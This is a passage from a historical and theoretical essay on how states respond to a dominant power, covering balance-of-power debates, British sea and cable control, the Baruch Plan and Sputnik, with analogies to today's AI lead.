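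The case studies are more useful for refuting a universal law than for estimating how often balancing fails. Scholars chose the eight systems, and several are famous because an empire won. Evidence on alliances in ancient India or the Americas is thin. A defender of balance-of-power theory could argue that the balance eventually returns, since Rome and Assyria both fell, but a theory that allows four centuries for this would be nearly useless to a foreign minister. Daniel Nexon, who reviewed four books on the subject, reached a similar verdict in Duck of Minerva's *W(h)ither balance-of-power theory?* (2009). He thinks the combined evidence refutes the stronger versions of the theory but not a weaker one, in which states feel pressure to balance even though a balance need not result.

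### Free riding and the threshold

Restraining a dominant state is a public good because every government that fears the leader benefits, including those that contributed nothing. Each would therefore like the others to contribute instead. Joining a coalition also exposes a government to punishment before the coalition is strong enough to protect it. An example with invented numbers shows how these problems change as the leader grows.

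Suppose five equally strong rivals face a leader, and a coalition succeeds if it is at least as strong as the leader. Success is worth 10 to every rival, whether or not it joined. Each rival that joins loses 3. A government's decision affects the outcome only if the coalition would be exactly one member short without it, so the value of joining is 10 times the probability of this. The last two columns show this value when the government thinks each of the other four has an 80% or a 50% chance of joining.

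| Leader's share of power | Each rival's share | Rivals needed | Value of joining at 80% | Value of joining at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 14% | 3 | 1.5 | 3.8 |
| 40% | 12% | 4 | 4.1 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 10% | 5 | 4.1 | 0.6 |
| 55% | 9% | no coalition is enough | 0 | 0 |

In the first row, a government that trusts the others does best to stay out and free ride, because they will probably manage without its help. When the leader's share rises to 40%, the same government should join, because the coalition now probably needs it. This roughly matches what Levy and Thompson found in Europe, where states systematically resisted near-dominant leaders but not weaker ones.

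A government that doubts that the others will join should itself join against a leader with 30% of the power, but not against one with 40%, even though a coalition could still match the leader at well above that share. At 50% every rival has to take part, so the leader can block the coalition by buying off just one of them. If the leader can also punish those who join, raising what a government loses by joining from 3 to 5, no government in the table should join at any share of power. But if failure would mean conquest, and success is therefore worth 30 instead of 10, even the doubtful government should join against a leader with 40%. Fear of invasion could therefore overcome mutual distrust in Europe in a way that irritation with a distant sea power could not.

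Wohlforth argued in *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), when most scholars expected American primacy to be brief, that the United States was already too powerful for balancing to make sense, and that its dominance was therefore durable and peaceful. Geography strengthened his case, because the other large powers sit close together in Eurasia, and one that armed itself to match the United States would first frighten its neighbours, who would turn to Washington. In *World Out of Balance* (2008), Brooks and Wohlforth developed this into a general claim that more power provokes more balancing up to a threshold, as in the traditional theory, but makes balancing less likely beyond it. *The Security Curve and International Politics*, by Davide Fiammenghi, draws the same idea as a curve on which a state becomes safer as it grows, then less safe as others combine against it, and finally safer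 again once resistance is hopeless.

The threshold argument has done well as a forecast. More than 25 years after Wohlforth's article, no coalition of major powers has allied against the United States. But the argument is hard to test, because nobody has specified in advance what share of power marks the threshold, so one can always place it just below the leader's current share. The forecast also looks weaker if China's large military build-up counts as balancing. Defense Priorities, a think tank that favours a more restrained American foreign policy, calls such build-ups "internal balancing" and gives them the same standing as alliances.

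Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), accepted that American primacy might last but disputed that it was peaceful. If no great power can balance the leader, a weak state that quarrels with it has no protector, as was the case for Iraq in 2003. The absence of balancing may therefore harm some small states even if it benefits great powers.

Technology is now central to the dispute about whether the threshold still holds. Brooks and Wohlforth have argued more recently that China is not a peer of the United States because American technological advantages are large and the barriers to catching up are high. A reply from the Cato Institute disagrees, concluding from the same indicators that unipolarity is over. Evidence from AI supports either side, depending on the measure. The United States has so much of the world's AI computing power that no coalition could match its share. But Chinese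 models trail American ones by only months, so the barrier to catching up is hardly prohibitive for China, though it may be for other states.

Christopher Layne argues in "The Unipolar Illusion Revisited" (2006) that a state that wants to balance against a dominant power may first try to close the economic and technological gap, because arming too early would be risky. He calls this "economic prebalancing". If he is right, the lack of a coalition so far does not show that states have accepted the leader. They could be investing in chips and laboratories now so that they have the option to balance later, though such spending may equally be ordinary industrial policy.

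### Soft balancing and the war in Iraq

To some scholars, resistance finally seemed to begin with the American invasion of Iraq in 2003. France, Germany and Russia fought the plan at the United Nations, and Turkey's parliament refused, by three votes, to let American troops invade from Turkish soil. Robert Pape, in "Soft Balancing against the United States" (2005), argued that the Bush administration's doctrine of preventive war had made major powers doubt American intentions for the first time in decades. These powers could not match American arms, so they tried to make using them slower and more expensive. Pape thought this cooperation could also build the trust that a military coalition would later need, which would reduce the distrust described in the table.

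In an article published the same year, T. V. Paul set out three conditions under which states would choose this method. The leading state's conduct must worry them without threatening their sovereignty. They must depend on that state for economic or security goods that they cannot easily replace, and they must resist discreetly enough that it cannot easily retaliate. Many countries that rent American AI models are in a similar position.

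Brooks and Wohlforth replied that other motives explained the same events better. Gerhard Schröder was fighting a close German election in 2002, and opposing the war won him votes. Turkish deputies feared a Kurdish state on their border and the loss of trade, and most of their voters opposed the war. In their preface, Brooks and Wohlforth recall a senior professor claiming that only supporters of Bush's foreign policy would dismiss the constraints on American power. One of the two answered that he disapproved of that policy. In "Waiting for Balancing" (2005), Keir Lieber and Gerard Alexander looked for increases in military spending and new alliances, and found little of either. They argued that the definition of soft balancing was too loose to separate it from ordinary diplomatic friction. They thought most governments did not feel threatened, because the United States was pursuing terrorists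 and a few hostile regimes.

To tell soft balancing from disagreement over a policy, one needs to observe what a government does when it does not object to the policy itself. A state that merely disagrees will oppose a war it dislikes and help with the next one it supports. A state that is soft balancing wants to limit the leader's freedom of action in general, so it should resist even when it shares the leader's aim, and keep resisting after the policy changes. It should also accept some losses to reduce what the leader can do. If Brazil objected to an American rule on cloud security, for example, one would ask whether it would accept the same rule from Japan.

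The war's opponents mostly behaved as states do in an ordinary disagreement. Germany let the United States use its bases and airspace throughout the invasion, although closing them would have hampered American forces far more than speeches at the United Nations did. In May 2003 France, Germany and Russia voted for the resolution that recognised the American and British occupation authority. In 2004 France and the United States co-sponsored a resolution that called for Syrian troops to leave Lebanon. The best evidence for Pape's view is a meeting in April 2003 at which France, Germany, Belgium and Luxembourg proposed a European military headquarters separate from NATO. Such a headquarters would have reduced Europe's reliance on the United States whatever happened in Iraq. But *World Out of Balance* (2011), a symposium on Brooks and Wohlforth's book, dismisses the meeting, nicknamed the "chocolate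 summit", as derisory, and little came of the plan.

Apart from Russia, the leading opponents were all American allies. Their resistance is some evidence of how allies restrain a state they depend on for protection, but much weaker evidence of what India or Indonesia would do.

### An offshore leader and small neutrals

If the pattern at sea carries over to AI, the United States' technological lead should not cause other states to form a military coalition against it. The United States is far from most other countries and wants to sell to them, and a coalition against it would be hard to organise. More states should align with it than against it, and a larger lead should strengthen this tendency. China would benefit less from an equal lead because it has land borders with fourteen countries.

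An AI leader can withdraw shared benefits from a single country more easily than Britain could as a naval power, and other governments know it. A navy that keeps pirates off a sea lane protects nearly everyone who sails there, and shutting out one country requires a blockade, which is visible and expensive. An AI company can cut off a country by closing its accounts. If states tolerated sea powers because they shared in the benefits, then naval history is a weaker guide to how they will respond to an AI leader that rations access than to one that sells to everyone.

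Open-weight models also change the free-riding problem. A state can stay out of a military coalition and hope that others will fight, but in AI one country can pay to train a model that every other country can download. China already does much of this for its own commercial and political reasons. Governments that want an alternative to American systems can therefore have one without negotiating a coalition, sharing its costs or offending Washington with a treaty. This kind of resistance would not show up in a count of alliances.

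None of these studies was designed to explain small neutral states. Levy and Thompson included only great powers, which number between five and eight at most times, and asked whether they allied against the leader. A great power can hope to tip the balance by joining an alliance, but in the terms of the table, the decision of a small state such as Singapore or Austria almost never matters to the outcome, so it has little reason to take on the burden. Its realistic choices are to keep quiet, stay neutral, sell to both sides or seek a protector, and a study that records only great-power alliances includes none of these.

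The great-power sample also omits the states that sea powers treated worst. Britain rarely threatened to conquer France, but it conquered most of India from the sea, and the Dutch did the same in Java. Gartzke and Lindsay note that oceans have made conquest easier since antiquity. Small states today are in less danger of invasion than the Indian and Javanese states were, but they have no better reason to assume that a leading power will treat them as it treats great powers.

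## Neutral states and British control of sea and cable, 1780–1914

Small neutral states had frequent dealings with British sea power, though studies of great-power alliances leave them out. In wartime the Royal Navy could stop a neutral Danish or Dutch merchant ship and confiscate its cargo. A century later British companies carried most of the world's overseas telegrams, and British censors could hold them back.

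Technology accounted for only part of Britain's naval lead. From 1779 the Royal Navy covered its warships' hulls with copper, which kept off weed and shipworm, so they sailed faster and spent less time in dock. But Britain also had more ships, better dockyards and more experienced crews, and its rivals soon began coppering their own ships.

### The league of 1780

During the American War of Independence, Britain also fought France and Spain. French shipyards needed timber, hemp and tar from the Baltic, which neutral ships carried. Britain treated these "naval stores" as contraband and claimed the right to seize any French property it found on a neutral ship. According to the encyclopedia article *Armed Neutrality*, Britain mainly searched Dutch ships for goods bound for America, because the Dutch island of St Eustatius was the centre of that trade.

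Catherine II of Russia responded with a declaration, which the historian Shatokhina-Mordvintseva dates to 10 March 1780. According to American Foreign Relations' *Armed Neutralities*, Britain was pressing her for an alliance, while the other northern powers wanted her help in protecting their neutrality. Spain had also angered her that winter by seizing Russian ships. Her declaration demanded that neutral ships be free to trade with countries at war and along their coasts. It also demanded that enemy goods on neutral ships be safe unless they were contraband, which meant arms and munitions but not timber or hemp, and that a port count as blockaded only if warships were close enough to make entry dangerous.

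Denmark-Norway and Sweden joined Russia that summer, Prussia and Austria followed in 1781, and Portugal and Naples had joined by 1783. They had commercial as well as legal reasons. *The Industrial Revolution*, an economic history, points out that smaller maritime states could take over carrying trade while the war hampered British merchants. In London, Lord Camden complained that "the Queen of the Seas was now deposed", according to a letter in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 9*.

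The Royal Navy outnumbered the members' fleets combined, but Britain did not want Russia as another enemy and mostly left the league's ships alone. After the Dutch Republic decided in November 1780 to join, however, Britain declared war on it in December, giving Dutch dealings with the American rebels as the reason. This let Russia treat the quarrel as outside the league's purpose, and it did not fight for the Dutch. British forces captured St Eustatius in February 1781. Only days before signing the convention with Russia, Denmark had agreed with Britain that most naval stores were contraband. The league's members did trade with less interference until the war ended in 1783 and the league lapsed, so Catherine was too harsh if, as is said, she called it an "armed nullity".

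### The league of 1800 and Copenhagen

The dispute returned during Britain's war with revolutionary France. Neutral governments had begun sending merchant ships in convoys escorted by a warship, whose captain would vouch for their cargoes. In July 1800 a Danish frigate, the *Freya*, resisted a British search in the Channel, and the British captured it and its convoy. Tsar Paul I revived the league in December with Denmark-Norway, Sweden and Prussia. They repeated the demands of 1780 and added that the escort captain's word should exempt a convoy from search.

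Paul also had a quarrel with Britain over Malta, unrelated to neutral trade. British forces had taken the island from the French in September, and Britain would not hand it to him, although he claimed to be head of the knights who had once ruled it. He retaliated by detaining British merchant ships in Russian ports. The British government feared that the league would help France and cut off the Baltic timber that its navy needed.

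Britain sent a fleet to the Baltic before the league's members could combine their ships. On 2 April 1801 Horatio Nelson attacked the Danish line at Copenhagen with twelve ships of the line. At least 367 Danes and more than 250 British sailors died. Denmark agreed to a ceasefire a week later and suspended its membership. Russian officers had already murdered Paul in March, and his son Alexander wanted peace. In June Russia conceded that Britain could take enemy goods from neutral ships and that warships could search convoys. In return Britain accepted a narrower list of contraband and a stricter definition of blockade. Denmark and Sweden later accepted the same terms. The league had collapsed within four months, but its members still gained the concessions on contraband and blockade.

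After 1801, Denmark tried to stay neutral. In 1807 Britain, afraid that Napoleon would seize the Danish fleet, bombarded Copenhagen and took most of the fleet. Denmark then joined Napoleon and remained his ally until 1814. The balance of naval power had not changed much between 1801 and 1807, so the attack explains Denmark's choice much better than Britain's naval lead does.

The timing of both leagues also suggests that neutral states were reacting to Britain's conduct rather than its strength. The Royal Navy was the world's strongest for most of the ten years of peace after 1783, and by a wider margin after 1815, yet no neutral league formed against it in either period. Governments combined when Britain was stopping their ships. Britain later gave up much of what they had objected to while keeping its naval lead. It suspended its claim to seize enemy goods on neutral ships when it went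 to war with Russia in 1854, and in 1856 it signed the Declaration of Paris, which made the change permanent and required blockades to be effective.

Such leagues were rare, but Kulsrud's history of maritime neutrality up to 1780 lists others in 1613, 1691 and 1693. Governments' support for neutral trade depended on their own position. During the American Civil War the United States had the blockading navy and took the position Britain usually took, while Britain defended neutral trade, as American Foreign Relations notes. The leagues of 1780 and 1800 needed a great power. Denmark and Sweden had complained for years, but it was Russia's support that made Britain cautious, and Denmark was the member that Britain attacked.

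### A British cable network

Britain's lead in telegraph cables was more clearly technological. British firms had the factories, the capital and most of the specialised ships, and the empire supplied customers. Daniel Headrick's *The Invisible Weapon* (1991), a history of telecommunications and international politics, puts the British share of the world's submarine cables at about two thirds in 1892 and 56% in 1908. The network grew quickly in those years, reaching about 406,000 km by 1903, according to Müller and Tworek's *The telegraph and the bank*. So British firms were still adding cable while their share fell.

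Paul Kennedy's article "Imperial Cable Communications and Strategy, 1870–1914" (1971) describes how British planners came to want "all-red" routes, which touched land only in British territory. Private companies had little reason to build the less profitable routes, so Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand paid for a cable across the Pacific, which opened in 1902. The contract price was £1,795,000, about what the battleship *Dreadnought* cost a few years later. In 1911 the government's defence committee calculated that an enemy would have to cut 49 cables to isolate the British Isles.

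Other governments learned how exposed they were to British control of the cables during the Boer War, which Britain fought against two small republics in southern Africa from October 1899. In February 1900 Robert Hanbury, a Treasury minister, told the House of Commons that Britain had suspended code and cipher telegrams to and from a long list of territories (Hansard, 1900). The list included French Madagascar, German East Africa and Portuguese Mozambique, none of which was at war. All other telegrams had to pass a censor at Aden or Cape Town. Hanbury cited an article of the International Telegraph Convention that let any government suspend the service if it notified the others at once. France and Germany had accepted it too, so they had little legal ground for complaint.

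Britain partly relaxed the rules within months. By late March it allowed code messages to Lourenço Marques, the Portuguese port nearest the Boer republics, but not to its own South African colonies. According to Hansard, a member of Parliament protested at the discrimination, and the government replied that it made the distinction for military reasons. Foreign complaints may also have had some influence, but there is no evidence of that in the exchange.

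Owning a short cable did not help much. France had owned a line from Madagascar to Mozambique since 1895, but beyond Mozambique its messages went over British cables. A French governor who wanted to write to Paris in code needed an independent route all the way.

### What the French and German cables bought

France and Germany had started on such routes before the censorship began. The French line to Cape Cod opened in 1898, and German investors founded a company for a line to New York early in 1899. Both wanted cheaper and faster service as well as secrecy, so they were partly responding to British dominance of the business. The Boer War made the political case more urgent, and afterward came lines to Africa, East Asia and South America that would have been hard to justify by traffic alone. The lengths in the table are rounded.

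| Line | Owner | Opened | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brest to Cape Cod | French company | 1898 | 5,900 km |
| Emden to New York, via the Azores | German company | 1900 | nearly 8,000 km |
| Vancouver Island to Australia and New Zealand | British, Canadian, Australian and New Zealand governments | 1902 | 14,500 km |
| Brest to Dakar | French government | 1905 | over 4,000 km |
| Celebes to Guam and Shanghai, via Yap | German-Dutch company | 1905 | 6,000 km |
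| Emden to Pernambuco, via Tenerife and Monrovia | German company | 1911 | over 9,000 km |

The German line to New York would have cost about £1 million at the Pacific cable's price per kilometre. Germany's share of the world's cables rose from about 2% in 1892 to 7% in 1908, by Headrick's count, while the French share stayed near 9%.

The line from Celebes is the closest parallel to the choice an outside state faces today. The Netherlands was neutral, could not match British cables, and depended on them to reach the Dutch East Indies. It joined Germany in subsidising a company whose cable met an American one at Guam. This gave Dutch officials a second route without an alliance, but they also began to depend on Germany and the United States.

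Germany's cable network was less independent than its length suggests. A British firm made and laid the first German cable to New York because Germany did not yet have the factories or ships. The cable passed through the Azores, which belonged to Portugal, an old British ally. Every line to the Atlantic left Germany through the North Sea and the English Channel. Within hours of declaring war in August 1914, Britain sent a cable ship to cut five German cables there. Germany then had to use wireless, which the British could intercept, or neutral countries' cables, some of which passed through Britain. The British network stayed "essentially uninterrupted" through the war, according to the Museum of the History of Science, Oxford, thanks to its spare routes and the navy's protection.

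So the German cables gave useful protection against censorship when Britain was fighting someone else, but almost none when it was fighting Germany. In the earlier calculation, this means the share of the loss a fallback leaves uncovered depended on which war broke out. French cables did better in 1914 because France was on Britain's side.

Müller and Tworek describe the network as the work of entrepreneurs and investors who operated across borders, and even some nominally French companies had London owners. This is a reason not to treat the whole network as an instrument of the British state. Foreign customers used British cables for decades because the service was good. The censorship mattered because it showed customers in neutral countries that the British government could override the companies during a war.

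### The Boer War at sea

Britain searched ships as well as telegrams during the Boer War. Campbell's *Trading with the Enemy* describes a November 1899 warning to German merchants to consider avoiding British ships for goods bound for South Africa, because Britain might detain the cargo. German ships were not safe either. In the following weeks, the Royal Navy seized three German mail steamers on suspicion of carrying contraband for the Boers, found none, and released them.

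German opinion was already hostile to Britain. Campbell's *The Neutrality of European Powers* reports that a mass meeting at Göttingen in October had backed the Boers "because we Germans must take sides against the English". The German government nevertheless stayed neutral. Russia suggested early in 1900 that it, France and Germany should jointly press for mediation, but Berlin wanted all three to guarantee one another's territory first, which would have required France to accept the loss of Alsace-Lorraine. Although the continental powers disliked what Britain was doing, they distrusted one another too much to act.

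The seizures had a more lasting effect on the German navy. Kaiser Wilhelm II used them to argue for a bigger fleet, and in June 1900 the Reichstag approved a law that doubled the planned number of battleships. The seizures made the law easier to pass, but the policy was older. Admiral Tirpitz had named Britain as Germany's most dangerous naval enemy in 1897, and the first expansion law dates from 1898.

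### The Crowe Memorandum

On 1 January 1907 Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk at the Foreign Office who had grown up in Germany, finished a secret paper on how Britain should treat that country. In *Memorandum on the Present State of British Relations with France and Germany*, Crowe (1907) reviewed Britain's recent agreement with France and then asked why the world tolerated British naval supremacy.

Crowe thought Britain's command of the sea gave other states reason to form a coalition against it. A state that rules the sea is in effect the neighbour of every country with a coast, so all of them have reason to fear it. (Mearsheimer's claim about the stopping power of water implies nearly the opposite.) An island that imported its food could not hold out for long against a general combination. Crowe concluded that Britain was safe only as long as its policy served interests that most other nations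 shared. The most important was national independence, which Britain protected by opposing any state that threatened to dominate Europe. The next was trade. Because Britain kept its markets open, he argued, other countries feared its navy less than they would have feared a protectionist's. Each would have preferred to rule the sea itself, but its second choice was Britain. Lord Fitzmaurice, a junior minister, thought the remarks on free trade "very well put".

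Crowe thought Germany could not expect the same tolerance, because it already had the strongest army in Europe. If it gained the strongest navy as well, the rest of the world would have to combine against it. He could not tell whether German leaders were aiming at supremacy or merely blundering, but he thought Britain need not decide, since the danger was the same either way. His advice was milder than his reputation suggests. He advised Britain not to oppose German trade, coaling stations or landing rights for cables. He also advised against trying to dictate the size of the German fleet, since that would only encourage Germany to build. Britain should instead lay down two ships for every German one and stop making concessions without getting something in return.

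### Did other states behave as Crowe expected?

Tirpitz had made the opposite bet. He wanted a fleet strong enough that Britain, even after winning a war against Germany, would be too weak to face France and Russia. He also hoped the fleet would make Germany a more attractive ally. The plan assumed that Britain would remain on bad terms with the other naval powers.

Britain allied with Japan in 1902 and settled its colonial disputes with France in 1904 and with Russia in 1907. By August 1914 it had about 29 modern battleships and battlecruisers to Germany's 17. That was short of Crowe's two-to-one ratio, but the only other major naval power to have joined Germany's challenge was its ally Austria-Hungary.

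Crowe himself explained the French agreement largely by how governments had behaved. Britain and France began talks in 1903, at first wanting only to remove causes of friction. In 1905 Germany threatened France over Morocco to split it from Britain, but this strengthened the partnership. By the end of the crisis in 1906, Crowe wrote, the understanding contained "an element of common resistance to outside dictation and aggression".

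These alignments fit Crowe's theory of shared interests, but fear of a nearby land power explains them equally well, as it does the coalition against Napoleon. Japan allied with Britain mainly because of Russia. France wanted Morocco and had a stronger German army on its border. Both had reason to side with Britain whether or not they admired free trade.

Crowe was also an official of the leading state, explaining to his colleagues why foreigners ought to accept its position. He called Britain the natural protector of weaker communities less than seven years after it had annexed the two Boer republics. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the Foreign Office's most senior civil servant, replied that Crowe had made German policy look like an unbroken record of misdeeds. He thought the protests over the mail steamers were partly excusable. He suggested that the empire must look, to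 a foreigner who read the British press, like a giant sprawled across the globe with gouty fingers and toes, which screamed whenever anyone came near.

Germany is the strongest case here of a state reacting to the lead itself, because it began building against the Royal Navy before Britain had interfered with its ships in the Boer War, though it was also a great power with ambitions overseas. Denmark and the Netherlands, which had suffered far more from British sea power, built no fleets to challenge it and wanted rules about what Britain could do to their trade. They nearly got them in 1909, when a conference in London, with Crowe among the British delegates, agreed on lists of goods that no belligerent could treat as contraband. The House of Lords blocked the legislation in 1911, and Britain never ratified the agreement. When war began in August 1914, the British government said it would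 follow the rules with changes of its own, and then steadily extended the list of goods it would seize.

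## The American atomic monopoly and the Soviet lead in space, 1945–1962

In June 1946 the United States, then the only state with atomic bombs, offered to give them up once an international authority controlled the technology. This would have limited its lead far more strictly than the 1909 naval rules would have limited Britain's. In 1957 the Soviet Union took the lead in space by putting the first satellite, Sputnik, into orbit. The atomic monopoly let the United States protect its friends, while Sputnik mainly changed what people believed about Soviet strength. Comparing the two cases helps to separate the effects of protection from those of prestige.

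### The Baruch Plan

The American offer grew out of a March 1946 report by a group under Dean Acheson, a State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who ran a public electricity agency. The group argued that inspectors could not police national nuclear industries, because the same uranium and much of the same equipment can serve a power station or a bomb. It therefore proposed that an international authority own the mines and the dangerous plants. If a government seized a plant on its territory, the group reasoned, other governments would know at once and have time to respond.

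Bernard Baruch, the financier President Truman chose to present the plan, introduced it at the United Nations on 14 June and added penalties for violators, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and hand over its knowledge, but only in stages, as the control system began to work.

Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed reversing the order, so that governments would first ban atomic weapons, then destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty's taking effect, and work out controls later. Soviet officials objected that Baruch's plan would open their mines and factories to foreigners while the Americans still had bombs. They added that, without a veto, a majority friendly to Washington could vote to punish the Soviet Union. Both objections were accurate. But Gromyko's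 proposal would have required the United States to disarm before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building bombs of its own.

Moving in stages could not remove this difficulty. If the plan broke down halfway, American scientists would still know how to build a bomb, while the Soviet Union would have permanently lost the secrecy of its mines and factories. Ikenberry's account of strategic restraint assumes that a leader can give up enough to convince others of its restraint, but knowledge is hard to give up. Stalin may not have accepted any terms. He had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan.

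On 30 December 1946 the UN Atomic Energy Commission approved the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The ten included Egypt, Mexico and Brazil as well as close American allies. The vote was a diplomatic success for the United States but weak evidence that other states saw its lead as legitimate, because nine of the ten had no bombs to give up. The plan went no further, since the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

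### Britain and the McMahon Act

Britain voted for the plan. Nine days later, on 8 January 1947, six British ministers meeting in secret decided to build a bomb.

British scientists had some reason to think of the American bomb as partly theirs. In 1941, when American work was still slow, a British committee concluded that a bomb was feasible, and British scientists later joined the American project. At Quebec in August 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that neither country would use the bomb against a third without the other's consent. At Hyde Park in September 1944, they agreed that full collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat until both decided to end it. The American copy of the second agreement was misfiled among the papers of Roosevelt's naval aide, apparently because someone took the code name "Tube Alloys" for a naval matter.

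Congress knew of neither agreement when it passed the McMahon Act, which Truman signed on 1 August 1946. The Act stopped American officials from giving any other country, including Britain, information about nuclear weapons or about making the materials for them. Congress was mainly worried about Soviet spies, but the Act hurt Britain much more, because the Soviet Union had never had official access.

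British ministers resented the American monopoly. In October 1946, two of them nearly persuaded their colleagues that the country could not afford a plant to enrich uranium. Ernest Bevin, the foreign secretary, arrived late and overruled them. According to an official who was there, Bevin said he did not want any successor to be talked to the way the American secretary of state had just talked to him, and that Britain needed a bomb with a Union Jack on it. At a meeting in January 1947, he argued that Britain "could not afford to acquiesce in an American monopoly".

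The British programme began before the Act, although these remarks make the Act look like its cause. Attlee, the prime minister, wrote in August 1945 that the answer to an atomic bomb on London was an atomic bomb on another great city. His ministers approved a reactor to make plutonium that December, eight months before the Act. Margaret Gowing, the programme's official historian, thought the decision almost instinctive. In her account, ministers and officials took it for granted that a great power must have every major new weapon.

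Canada's experience also counts against denial as the main cause. Canadian scientists had taken part in the wartime project, and Canada had its own uranium and a small working reactor by September 1945. That December, its government told parliament that it did not intend to make atomic bombs. The McMahon Act later cut Canada off too, but this did not make it want the bomb, and it never built one.

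Britain already wanted its own atomic weapons, and the Act made them more expensive because British engineers had to work out for themselves much of what the Americans already knew. The Act also took away the cheaper option of sharing. In 1949 the two governments discussed an arrangement in which American plants would make most of the weapons and Britain would receive some of them. The talks collapsed after British police arrested the physicist Klaus Fuchs in February 1950 for spying for the Soviet Union. Britain's willingness to discuss the idea suggests that with full access it might have settled for a smaller programme, though probably not for none.

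Britain tested its first atomic bomb off Western Australia on 3 October 1952. Four weeks later the United States tested a thermonuclear device roughly 400 times as powerful, which left Britain still behind. Britain tested its own hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958 Congress allowed the exchange of weapon designs again, but only with allies that had made substantial progress by themselves, which in practice meant Britain. Congress had meant to keep nuclear weapons from spreading, but this condition rewarded Britain for developing them without permission.

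Sputnik also helped to restore the nuclear exchange between the United States and Britain, because a country that believes its lead is shrinking has more use for its allies' scientists. Relations had begun to recover from the Suez crisis earlier in 1957, but Eisenhower's promise to seek the change in the law came just three weeks after the launch. The Globalist's *America and Sputnik* (2004), an excerpt from a popular history, credits the satellite with bringing the two countries back together.

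Britain still depended on the United States after the exchange. In late 1962 the United States cancelled Skybolt, a missile Britain had counted on for its bombers. Harold Macmillan, the prime minister, had to ask President Kennedy for Polaris missiles instead.

### Protection and its limits

States allied with the United States despite its atomic secrecy. On 4 April 1949, nearly five months before the first Soviet atomic test, the United States, Canada and ten European states signed the treaty that created NATO. This fits Walt's theory, since the Soviet army was much closer. It also fits the pattern that Levy and Thompson found for sea powers.

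The bomb's own contribution is hard to isolate because the United States was also by far the richest country, with troops in Germany and a large aid programme in Western Europe. The communist takeover in Czechoslovakia in February 1948 and the Soviet blockade of West Berlin that June also alarmed West European governments. The blockade showed that the monopoly, though a large technological lead, was not a decisive one. The Soviet Union cut the roads and railways to the city even though it had no bomb, and the United States responded with an airlift. The United States had about 50 bombs, too few to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union, and had little wish to use them over a city's supplies.

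The Scandinavian governments faced the same American atomic monopoly and the same Soviet neighbour, but made different choices about alliances. In 1948 Sweden proposed a defence union with Norway and Denmark that would stay out of both blocs. Norway wanted a link to the Western powers, and when the talks failed in early 1949, Norway and Denmark joined NATO while Sweden remained neutral. Neutrality had failed to protect Norway and Denmark from German occupation in the Second World War, whereas Sweden had stayed out of the war. These different wartime experiences explain the split better than the atomic monopoly does.

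### Sweden, India and the Belgrade summit

Swedish interest in atomic weapons began within days of Hiroshima, when the head of the armed forces asked the country's defence research institute to find out what it could about the new bomb. The institute first worked on protection against nuclear attack, but by 1948 it was studying how Sweden might build a bomb. In 1954 the military leadership argued publicly for one. The governing Social Democrats were divided, and in 1958 they settled on a compromise that put off the decision and funded "protection research", which went further towards a weapon than the name implied. Sweden gave up the option in 1968 by signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

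Sweden therefore began its research in direct response to nuclear arms, but not out of fear of the American monopoly. Swedish planners were thinking about a Soviet invasion across the Baltic, and they expected the United States to be on their side, or at least not against them. Most of the programme also dates from after 1949, when the Soviet Union had bombs too. Sweden responded to the new technology by preparing against the neighbour it already feared, regardless of who had invented it.

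India's nuclear programme had other origins. The physicist Homi Bhabha proposed an institute for fundamental research in March 1944, before almost anyone in India could have known about the bomb. He and Jawaharlal Nehru, India's first prime minister from 1947, wanted electricity and a modern scientific establishment. Nehru also kept the military possibility open, saying in June 1946 that he hoped Indian scientists would use atomic power constructively, but that a threatened India would defend itself by every means it had. Indian leaders disliked proposals for an international authority to own nuclear materials, because India had large thorium deposits and hoped to use them for power stations.

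India's foreign policy came mostly from its struggle for independence. Nehru announced in September 1946 that India would keep away from rival power groups, a policy that suited a poor country that wanted aid from both sides without taking orders from either. Nuclear weapons affected India's public statements more than its alignment. After an American hydrogen bomb test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat in March 1954, Nehru called for an agreement to suspend all tests.

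Twenty-five governments attended the first summit of non-aligned states in Belgrade, from 1 to 6 September 1961. The Soviet Union resumed nuclear testing on the opening day, after a pause of almost three years. Nehru thought the danger of war between the superpowers should come first, while Sukarno of Indonesia and others gave more weight to colonialism. The leaders appealed to Kennedy and Khrushchev to negotiate. Their declaration asked for disarmament and a test ban, but much of it dealt with colonial rule and economic development.

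The participants had reasons for non-alignment that predated the nuclear arms race or had little to do with it. Tito had broken with Stalin in 1948, and Nasser wanted British troops out of Egypt. Nuclear arms gave these governments a common argument, because fallout from a superpower war would reach countries that had no part in it. The American monopoly had ended twelve years earlier, so the argument applied to both superpowers and was not a response to the American lead.

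### What Sputnik changed

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, using a missile its engineers had developed to carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. Anyone with a shortwave radio could hear the satellite's signal as it passed overhead. Hundreds of millions of people soon knew about Sputnik, whereas few outside government had known how many bombs the United States had in 1948.

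The United States Information Agency (USIA), which ran American propaganda abroad and studied foreign opinion, produced a first assessment in less than two weeks. According to NASA's summary, the USIA reported that American prestige had suffered a severe blow, that Soviet propaganda had become more believable, and that allies worried about a shift in the military balance. It also thought that near-hysteria in the United States had made friendly countries more anxious. The assessment was an informal analysis, not a survey. The Globalist mentions a Gallup poll that found American prestige lower in six of seven foreign cities.

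By July 1959 the first shock of Sputnik had passed. USIA's *Impact of US and Soviet Space Programs on World Opinion* (1959) concluded that the satellite had lastingly raised estimates of Soviet power, but that most people now expected a close race in space. The table gives the agency analysts' judgement of opinion in each area, though the evidence for parts of Asia was thin.

| Area | Relation to the United States | View of the two powers in 1959 |
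|---|---|---|
| Western Europe | mostly allies | United States ahead in science generally, Soviet Union ahead in space |
| Greece | ally | United States ahead in science generally, Soviet Union probably ahead in space |
| Turkey | ally | United States ahead in science generally and now ahead in space |
| Japan | ally | nearly level, with American quality against Soviet quantity |
| Latin America | mostly treaty partners | about level in space |
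| Africa | mostly colonies and new states | about level in space |
| Pakistan | ally | Soviet space achievements more impressive, though opinion was hard to judge |
| India | non-aligned | Soviet Union the world's scientific leader |

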